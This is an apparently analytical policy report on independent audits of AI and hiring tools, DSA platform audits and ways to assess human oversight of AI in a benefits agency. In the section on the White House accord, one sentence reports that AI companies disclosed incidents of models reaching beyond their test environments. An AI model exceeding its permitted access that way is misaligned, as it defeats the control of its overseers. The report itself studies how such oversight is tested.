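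Fear of liability probably kept some audits from being published. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to publish them. A poor result could have helped a federal regulator or a rejected applicant to sue, and a lawsuit could cost an employer far more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day. In the published audits, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. This is consistent with employers publishing mainly good results, but doesn't prove that they did.

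Auditors also had a lot of freedom. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, found no agreement on who counted as an independent auditor. Some employers had used another of their own departments as the auditor. One auditor said it would be very easy to pick rows of data that gave "stellar results". Another described a client that had no data on applicants' gender and assumed that half were women. Two interviewees said that helping companies prepare for audits and wider regulation paid better than the audits themselves, which gives audit firms a reason to keep their clients happy.

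In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find from the law's first 16 months, 116 in total, conducted by 11 auditors. In this larger set, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, so employers did not hide every bad result. But 83% of the audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants. If those applicants had all belonged to whichever group was being measured, up to 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If they had resembled the other applicants, the figure would have been 28%.

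Some of the audits could not have measured the tool's effects. In at least one, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even when data were missing for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

The city did little to correct this. In December 2025, according to DLA Piper, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". The city had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff made test calls to the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department responsible. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommended changes, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

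### Audits of large online platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor gives an opinion on each duty the platform has under the Act. According to Google's published reply to its second audit, an auditor who gives anything less than a fully positive opinion should recommend improvements and, where applicable, a deadline for making them.

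Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that 19 platforms and search engines went through the first round of audits in 2024, and that every report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions. In the second round, 19 services received a negative overall opinion, Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and only Stripchat received a fully positive one.

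The results for individual duties look much better. KPMG (2026), an audit firm, found that the share of positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% between the two rounds, while the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. The two sets of figures are compatible if failing one duty is enough to fail the whole audit. If each of 50 audited duties had an independent 6% chance of a negative result, the platform would have a 95% chance of failing at least one. An overall verdict that almost every platform fails is of little use for identifying which platforms are worse.

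The rise in positive opinions could mean that platforms improved, that auditors became more lenient, or that platforms chose more lenient auditors. The social media company X shows why the last possibility matters. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, was unusually critical, including about duties that the European Commission was already investigating. According to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), by the DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, X then hired a different firm, BDO, rather than working to implement FTI's recommendations. This doesn't show that BDO was lenient, and X may have had other reasons for changing auditors, but every audit firm could see that a critical auditor had lost a client.

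Platforms also influence what auditors measure. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that some audit reports disclosed compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined themselves. This carries the same risk as letting the benefits agency set its own targets.

An audit can also assess how a process is designed without testing whether it works in practice. BDO gave X a positive opinion with comments on its duty to tell users about ways to settle disputes out of court. In its reply, X (2025) says that BDO recommended no changes because X had defined processes for meeting the duty. This explanation doesn't show whether users received the information. Solarova and Pecher (2026), who examined how auditors checked three duties concerning algorithms, say that little is known about whether the audits ensure compliance.

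### Which features mattered

The table compares the four arrangements.

| Feature | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | New York City | EU platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random | The employer | The platform |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool | The employer | The platform |
| Who checked the auditor's work | The regulator, mostly as a formality | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20% of readings | The city, which reviewed 32 published audits | The Commission investigates some of the same duties |
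| What counted as a pass | A legal limit | A legal limit | The law set no pass mark | Legal duties, with some benchmarks set by platforms |
| What could follow a bad result | Fines or closure, but the regulator rarely relied on audits | Fines or closure | Nothing under this law, but possibly a lawsuit under others | Recommendations, and possibly action by the Commission |

Only the Gujarat comparison is an experiment. New York and the EU differ from Gujarat in too many ways for its results to show what central payment would have achieved in either place. Central payment would not have been enough in New York, because employers could still have declared themselves exempt.

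Still, the cases suggest that a ministry that wants accurate reports on its benefits agencies should collect a fee from every agency, assign assessors at random from a list of competent firms, and pay them enough to do the work. These steps would raise the grade for who controls the auditor from 2 towards 3 in the independence scheme described earlier. The ministry could also have a second firm repeat some of the first firm's work. It would then have to act on bad results, since Gujarat's plants had little reason to cut pollution until they expected the regulator to receive reports it could use.

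The ministry has its own conflict of interest, because a report of widespread wrongful suspensions would embarrass it too. A court, an audit office or a regulator would be a safer choice to run the pool.

### Why oversight is harder to re-check than pollution

In Gujarat, the colleges could return to the same pipe or chimney, measure the same pollutants with the same methods, and compare their readings with the auditor's. Pollution varies from day to day, but an honest auditor's readings should not be consistently lower than those from the re-checks.

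A second assessor can examine only what the agency recorded, and can't go back and check whether a caseworker was paying attention on 12 February. If the agency kept a copy of each sampled file as the caseworker saw it, a second firm could repeat 60 of the first firm's 300 reviews. If the first firm had falsely passed 15 files, the 60 would have about a 97% chance of including at least one of them. This would be a good check on the first firm's honesty. But if the agency had overwritten the files, both firms would be judging evidence that differed from what the caseworker saw.

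Planted-error tests are also hard to repeat. Caseworkers may have discussed the first test and become more alert before a second firm runs its own, so a different result would not show that the first firm was wrong. Having the second firm observe the original test or rescore its raw answers would be a better check.

Paying assessors for accuracy could backfire in cases that call for judgement. If experts agree on 85% of such cases, two honest firms would disagree on about nine out of 60. A bonus for matching the second firm would encourage the first to guess what the second would say. The ministry could instead base the bonus on avoiding errors anyone can verify, such as a misread wage record, or on files whose answers a panel has settled in advance.

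The comparison does hold in one respect. Gujarat's plants knew when audits would happen, though not re-checks, so they could run their pollution controls on the day of the audit. Caseworkers can similarly read more carefully while an assessor is watching.

### The cost for small deployers

Honest audits cost more. In Gujarat, the new fee was almost twice the average price under the old rules, not counting the cost of re-checks. A large benefits agency could probably afford such an increase, but a small charity or employer might not.

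Assessment costs much more per case for small organisations because an assessor needs almost as many files from them as from large ones. To show a failure rate below 5%, the agency would need 59 clean files, which would add only about 0.6% to its total review time. A small lender with 200 cases would still need 51, which would add about 25%.

Expensive approval procedures can deter small firms. The UK government cites a 2021 survey on cybersecurity certification, where the process took six months to a year on average and many firms opted out because of the cost. The survey covers a different kind of product, but a small company deploying AI would face the same problem.

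One solution is to let small deployers share an assessment, but New York's experience suggests caution. The law there let employers rely on pooled data from other users of the same tool, and Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit. Pooling is even less suitable for assessing human oversight, because evidence that reviewers at one lender are careful does not show that reviewers at another are.

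Random selection seems fairer. If an assessment costs €20,000 and a regulator examines one in 20 small deployers each year, an annual levy of €1,000 on each deployer would pay for the assessments. Every deployer would have a reason to keep its review working, because it could be selected. The regulator could not certify the 19 it had not examined, so customers who want a certificate from every supplier would not get one. Organisations that can stop someone's income or deny them medical care should still be assessed regularly, whatever their size.

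### Whether audits become a ritual

The strongest argument against building this market is that audits could become a ritual that produces the right documents and changes nothing else. Gujarat's old audit system worked much like this. The regulator barely used the reports because it thought they were inaccurate, and auditors had little reason to make them accurate when nobody used them. Providers told DRCF that assurance can become a checkbox exercise if standards exist without enforceable regulation.

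Assessment that is only a ritual can also do harm. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. Green's warning about oversight policies also applies, since a benefits agency could use a certificate to dismiss a claimant's complaint.

The Gujarat experiment is good evidence against the claim that this is inevitable, because the same audit firms became much more truthful under different rules. The evidence is weaker for human oversight, where re-checks are less reliable. The ministry could watch for signs of ritual by publishing how often each assessor gives an adverse opinion, what it charges, and what the agency changed afterwards. An assessor that never fails anyone deserves suspicion, although its clients may all be good, and so does a system in which nearly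 everyone fails and carries on as before.

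## Ways to attach effectiveness assessment to formal procedures

An assessment is less likely to become a formality if somebody has to act on the result. One way to ensure this is to attach the assessment to a procedure with legal or contractual force. Authorities could use assessments to enforce the EU AI Act. Governments could license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check AI systems against set criteria. AI companies could promise to hire outside auditors, as six of them did in an accord with the White House. Or a central body could assign and pay assessors.

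The Center for Democracy and Technology lists eight factors that it considers necessary for effective third-party assessment. It warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people, overlook the most important causes of risk, or neglect the harms that affect people most. Each of the four routes is prone to at least one of these failures.

| | EU market surveillance | Licensed IVO | White House accord | Central body (proposed) |
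|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the assessor | The authority, which may use its own inspectors | Usually the company, from organisations the state has approved | The AI company | The central body |
| What triggers an assessment | A complaint, an incident or the authority's own plans | Usually the company volunteers | A pledge | A legal duty in one proposal, the company's choice in another |
| Who sees the result | The authority and the organisation it inspected | The company, and others if state rules say so | A committee of the company's board | In one proposal, the company and the central body, with a summary for the public |
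| What follows a bad result | An order to fix the problem, and possibly a fine | The company goes without verified status | The committee should ensure that the company fixes the problem | In one proposal, corrections and a retest |
| Whether it covers human oversight in use | Yes, if inspectors decide to test it | Possibly in Connecticut | Only inside AI companies | Yes in one proposal |

### Using the EU AI Act

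The Act's conformity procedures cover only the provider's product, so they don't test whether the benefits agency's caseworkers catch wrong recommendations. The agency's system would still count as high-risk, because Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke benefits. An effectiveness assessment could fit into the Act in four other places.

One such procedure is the software company's post-market monitoring. In its sales contracts, the company could ask every agency to report how many planted errors its caseworkers received and how many they caught. The company would learn more from these figures than from override rates. It could ask for them under existing law, and the Commission could include them in its forthcoming voluntary template for monitoring plans, but forcing agencies to supply them would require a new law. The company couldn't fix every problem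 it found this way, since it has no say in how many caseworkers an agency employs.

A duty on deployers would address the problem more directly. Article 26 already requires the agency to assign competent people to oversight and support them. The Commission could recommend an independent assessment as a way for deployers to show that they have done this in its forthcoming guidelines on that article, but guidelines are not binding. An EU-wide duty to commission assessments would need an amendment, which seems unlikely soon because lawmakers have just postponed and softened parts of the Act. A national government could move faster. The Act leaves deployers' other duties under national law in place, so a ministry could make an annual assessment a condition of its agencies' funding.

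A harmonised standard could not impose such a duty, because the presumption of conformity it creates covers the requirements for the system, not the deployer's duties. But it could specify features for providers to build in so that someone can assess the system's oversight later. For example, the software could keep a copy of what the caseworker saw, accept fictional cases without stopping real payments, and export complete logs. The draft standard on human oversight has already been through public comment, so these features might have to wait for a later edition. Adding them requires no new law and seems a cheap improvement, since assessors under any of the four routes would need the same records.

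Market surveillance needs the least legal change. National authorities can already inspect the agency, and an inspector could repeat 300 reviews or ask to run a planted-error test. National law and the authority's budget may determine whether it can order such a test or pay an outside firm to run it. Article 99 of the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of deployers' duties. But it lets each country decide how far fines apply to public bodies, so the agency might pay nothing.

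Proving a breach could be harder than finding the problem. The Act sets no minimum catch rate, so an authority could not fine the agency merely because its caseworkers caught only 30% of wrong recommendations. It would have to show that they lacked the competence, training, authority or support that Article 26 requires. Giving caseworkers only 130 seconds per case, as in an earlier example, would be strong evidence of poor support. But if well-trained caseworkers with plenty of time still missed most errors, the agency might have complied with the law.

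EU rules go further for developers of general-purpose models. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that the AI Act's code of practice for these models specifies situations that call for an independent assessment, but warns that many assessors are small and could become financially dependent on the companies they examine. The European think tank interface wants the AI Office and member states to support this market with grants and competitions, and to consider expanding governments' own capacity to evaluate models. These measures would help with testing models, but testing caseworkers takes different skills.

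### Licensed verifiers in the United States

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists five state laws enacted in 2026 and three proposals that involve IVOs or similar auditors.

| Law or proposal | Status | What it does | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Creates an official IVO status, which would-be IVOs must obtain by 2028 | IVOs; nobody has to use one |
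| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Requires AI auditors to register by 2029 | AI auditors |
| Connecticut pilot | Enacted May 2026 | Lets the state select up to five IVOs to assess systems against its risk standards | AI systems whose companies volunteer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Requires annual independent audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | Orders a study of whether IVOs would be useful | Nobody yet |
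| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Would create a voluntary IVO licence | IVOs |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Would have licensed IVOs audit twice a year | Frontier models |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Would require an IVO assessment every six months | Very large frontier developers |

None of the five enacted laws requires an organisation that uses AI but doesn't develop it, such as a benefits agency, to have an assessment. Only Illinois makes audits mandatory, starting in 2028, and those audits cover catastrophic risks at frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models. Connecticut's pilot is the most relevant to ordinary deployments because it covers AI systems more generally, but it is voluntary for companies.

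Most of these measures therefore risk neglecting the harms that affect people most. Kalkar and colleagues similarly argue that if IVOs concentrate on frontier companies, the field could become very good at answering developers' questions without being much help to anyone deciding how to use AI. They would have each IVO assess a particular service or decision process and report the software version, the people affected, who has authority to decide, and which oversight processes it examined. For example, the same model could screen job applicants and draft emails, but only the screening might need an IVO.

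Under their design, an IVO could also examine logs, complaints and records of how people oversee the system, and interview the deployer's staff. This would cover human oversight in use far better than the enacted laws do. Kalkar and colleagues all work for organisations that are involved in AI evaluation and would gain from a wider market for it, but their point about everyday harm doesn't depend on that interest.

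Ordinary deployments are also harder to assess in a standard way. Chowdhury, one of the paper's co-authors, gave fathomai the example of an insurer's AI agent that judges whether a customer's challenge to a decision is valid. No ready-made benchmark exists for that agent, so an IVO would have to build a test for it, and perhaps another for the staff who supervise it.

### Legal protection for companies and verifiers

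Companies need a reason to volunteer for verification, and legal protection is an obvious one. In Connecticut, verification can give a company "evidentiary support" in civil cases. The federal discussion draft would instead protect the verifiers (IVOs), giving them immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct.

There are reasonable arguments for giving assessors some protection from liability. Few firms would sign opinions if every harmful AI decision could lead to a lawsuit against them. Fear of liability could also make assessments less useful. NTIA reports one commenter's view that AI audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions if auditors could be liable for false assurance. An assessor might then confirm that a stop button exists but refuse to estimate how many errors caseworkers miss.

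But the proposed immunity is too broad. Suppose a similar rule covered benefits systems, and an assessor drew a sample from a log without noticing that it omitted 1,000 decisions. The mistake would be careless but not wilful, so claimants harmed by those decisions could not sue the assessor.

It seems fairer to protect assessors who took reasonable care but were unlucky, for example because a properly drawn sample happened to contain no failures. An assessor who disclosed that the sample could miss failures should not have to pay damages if it does.

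Protection for verified companies could also encourage companies to look for lenient IVOs. If a software supplier expects to pay €2 million in damages over a system's lifetime and verification would halve that, verification would be worth €1 million to the supplier, many times the price of a thorough assessment.

Kalkar and colleagues would treat an IVO's findings as evidence and leave the decision to courts and regulators. A court could then give verification little weight if the harm came from something the IVO had not tested. If the law gave verified companies an automatic defence, the system could easily protect companies more than people.

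### Voluntary commitments by AI companies

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, including risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats.
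2. An internal team checks that these controls operate as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they identify.

The accord focuses on whether controls work, which is a better question than whether they exist. An external auditor could use it to examine human oversight inside an AI company, for example by testing whether staff notice in time that a model has reached a system it should not have access to. This test would be useful because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. But it would not show whether a benefits agency that uses one of those models oversees the model well.

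The companies did not agree on dates until December. Stan reports that by 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee.

A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to use, and it would write those standards itself. Because there is no deadline for finishing an audit and no definition of a qualified auditor, a company could meet every existing deadline without an auditor having tested anything.

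The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

A defender could reply that voluntary audits can start quickly and show lawmakers which rules would work. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. This argument is good if the companies publish enough for others to learn from the audits, but much weaker if only their boards see the reports.

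Anthropic and OpenAI have separately promised to embed outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on how such arrangements should work. It says AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings. The evaluators' work would include assessing the companies' oversight practices.

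Even detailed rules on independence can have gaps. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the Forum's own standard for evaluators overlooks recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator who depends on a company for future access has a reason to write a favourable report now, even if they own no shares in it and have never worked there. This problem is harder to address with better disclosure.

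### A central body that assigns assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that AI companies no longer choose their own auditors. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. The Federation argues that recent Supreme Court rulings have constrained the independence and expertise of federal agencies, making it harder for them to do this work themselves.

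Assignment stops companies from hiring several auditors and publishing only the most favourable result. The Gujarat experiment also supports assignment, but tested it only in combination with central payment and re-checks.

The opt-in fee is a weakness, because companies that expect bad results can stay out. The scheme could still work if large buyers required participation. For example, if ministries bought only from suppliers in the scheme, a supplier might lose more by staying out than by receiving a critical report.

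The Federation's proposal focuses on testing models before release, so it would need a wider remit to cover the agency's caseworkers. Direct government oversight could also expose the clearinghouse to the same political influence that worries the Federation.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund instead. They cite two precedents: the mandatory fees that the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, collects from public companies, and the fees that drug companies pay towards government reviews of new medicines. Voluntary funding leaves an independent body more exposed to its funder's decisions. Meta initially put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, but the board still relies on Meta for further money.

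An administrator would manage the compulsory fund, and neither AI companies nor IVOs would help govern it. To bid for an assessment, an IVO would submit a plan naming the question, the software version, the people affected, the methods and the evidence it needs. A committee would rule out unqualified bidders before comparing costs. The winning IVO would receive its fee as it completed stages of the work, and could not earn more by reaching a favourable conclusion or finding more failures.

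If several IVOs were qualified, the administrator could rotate assignments or have them compete. Rotation seems safer for routine assessments, because IVOs that compete for every job may learn to propose whatever the committee likes. The fund would also reserve money for repeating assessments, and neither the company nor the original IVO could block a repeat.

Assessors would be checked too. Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing simulated cases into the assessors' ordinary work without telling them which are simulated, much like the planted-error tests that assessors run themselves.

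Paying assessors centrally does not help if they can't get the records. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which depended on an outside software developer for data about its automated system. When state auditors asked for that data, the agency failed to provide credible, complete and timely information, which impeded the audits.

To prevent this, developers would be legally required to share information with IVOs that assess their customers' systems. A neutral body would settle disputes over access. The IVO could also report that it had insufficient evidence, as an auditor does when giving no opinion.

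### The benefits agency under two routes

Suppose the agency's software supplier volunteers for verification under a law that lets it choose an approved IVO. The IVO tests version 4.2 and finds that 2% of the software's recommended suspensions are wrong. The state's standard allows 3%, so the system passes, and the supplier advertises the result.

The IVO did its job properly, but it did not examine the caseworkers' review. In the ordinary quarter described earlier, caseworkers caught only 60 of the 200 wrong recommendations, so 140 claimants wrongly lost payments. Those claimants would see a verified system and have no reason to think the caseworkers' review was failing. If one of them sued the supplier, the supplier might use the verification in its defence.

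Suppose a law requires an assessment of any AI-assisted process that can stop people's income, and a central fund assigns the assessor. The assessment plan covers both the caseworkers and the software, and the supplier must hand over its list of known weaknesses. The assessor repeats 300 reviews, finds four wrongful suspensions, and concludes that caseworkers miss far more errors than the agency's criterion allows.

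Under the arrangements Kalkar and colleagues propose, the agency and the body that oversees IVOs would receive the full report. The agency would have to document its corrections, and the assessor would test whether they worked. A regulator or court could get the full report if the agency needed to take corrective action. Claimants would see a public statement of the overall result and its limitations.

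Even this would not be enough for most of the people harmed. The agency could repay the four claimants in the sample straight away, but another 136 would still be among the 9,550 confirmed suspensions that nobody had rechecked. Reviewing those at 20 minutes each would take almost 3,200 hours, or about 23 hours for each wrongful suspension found.

A targeted search could take much less time. If 100 of the remaining errors came from late wage records and the agency could identify 1,000 files with that problem, it could find those errors in about 330 hours. The agency should also write to everyone whose payments it stopped, because claimants can't learn from a public statement about the catch rate that their own case may be wrong.

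The second route requires laws and institutions that do not yet exist, but no new technology. An agency in the EU could get closest to it under current law if its ministry required the assessment and an independent audit office chose the assessor.

### The case against another layer

The agency may already answer to a data protection authority, a public audit office and a market surveillance authority. Another assessor could ask for the same logs and interview the same caseworkers. The compulsory fund would also need an administrator, a body to approve IVOs, organisations to certify individual evaluators, and institutions to validate their methods. Many of these bodies do not exist or have no mandate for this work.

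A strong objection to assessing every AI system is that it would duplicate existing checks. Kalkar and colleagues accept that a developer's own tests or existing sector rules are sometimes enough. They would reserve independent verification for riskier uses, judging risk by factors such as how severe and reversible the harm is and whether people can contest the decision. The objection is weaker for the benefits agency if none of its existing supervisors tests whether caseworkers catch errors. If an audit office had already repeated 300 reviews that year, a new assessor should use those results instead of repeating the work.

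Cost is a separate problem. Desai warns that if assurance becomes too expensive for smaller firms, it will leave gaps in the market. Even a large agency might have better uses for the money. The earlier estimate put the specialists' time for an assessment at about €14,000. If a caseworker costs €35 an hour, that would pay for 400 hours, enough for 1,200 more 20-minute reviews. An agency that already knows its caseworkers have about two minutes per case should hire more of them before paying for an assessment to confirm the problem. An assessment is more valuable when the agency seems to have enough caseworkers but nobody knows whether their review works.

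An official licence could also create false comfort by making weak evidence look stronger. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that it remains notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The US government had designated certain agencies to rate securities, but banks paid for the ratings and could go to another agency if the first refused to give the top grade. Investors relied on these grades, many of which proved badly wrong when the housing market collapsed. The comparison is a good argument against licensing IVOs while letting companies choose among them, but a weaker one against assessors whom companies neither choose nor pay.

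Another view is that regulators should inspect organisations directly. A public inspector has no client to lose, can often demand records that a private assessor has to request, and may be able to order changes. Poland's Supreme Audit Office, for example, exposed problems with the country's job-centre scoring system.

Public inspection can also fail, as New York City's weak checks on hiring audits and the Michigan auditors' trouble getting data show. The Federation's concern about political influence also applies, especially when a government inspects its own agencies.

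Staffing is the main practical limit. If an assessment takes 233 hours and an inspector works 1,400 hours a year, one inspector can complete six a year. A regulator would need 50 inspectors to assess 300 organisations every year, but only ten to assess a random fifth of those organisations. Few market surveillance authorities are likely to have that many people who can design a planted-error test.

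A regulator can keep control of an assessment without employing every specialist itself. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, can require a firm to be reviewed by an independent "skilled person". The authority can appoint the reviewer, and the firm pays. A regulator could use the same model to assess a bank's loan officers. For a benefits agency, an independent public audit office seems the better choice, because it could hire a psychologist and a benefits specialist, use its own powers to obtain the records, and report to parliament instead of the agency's own ministry.
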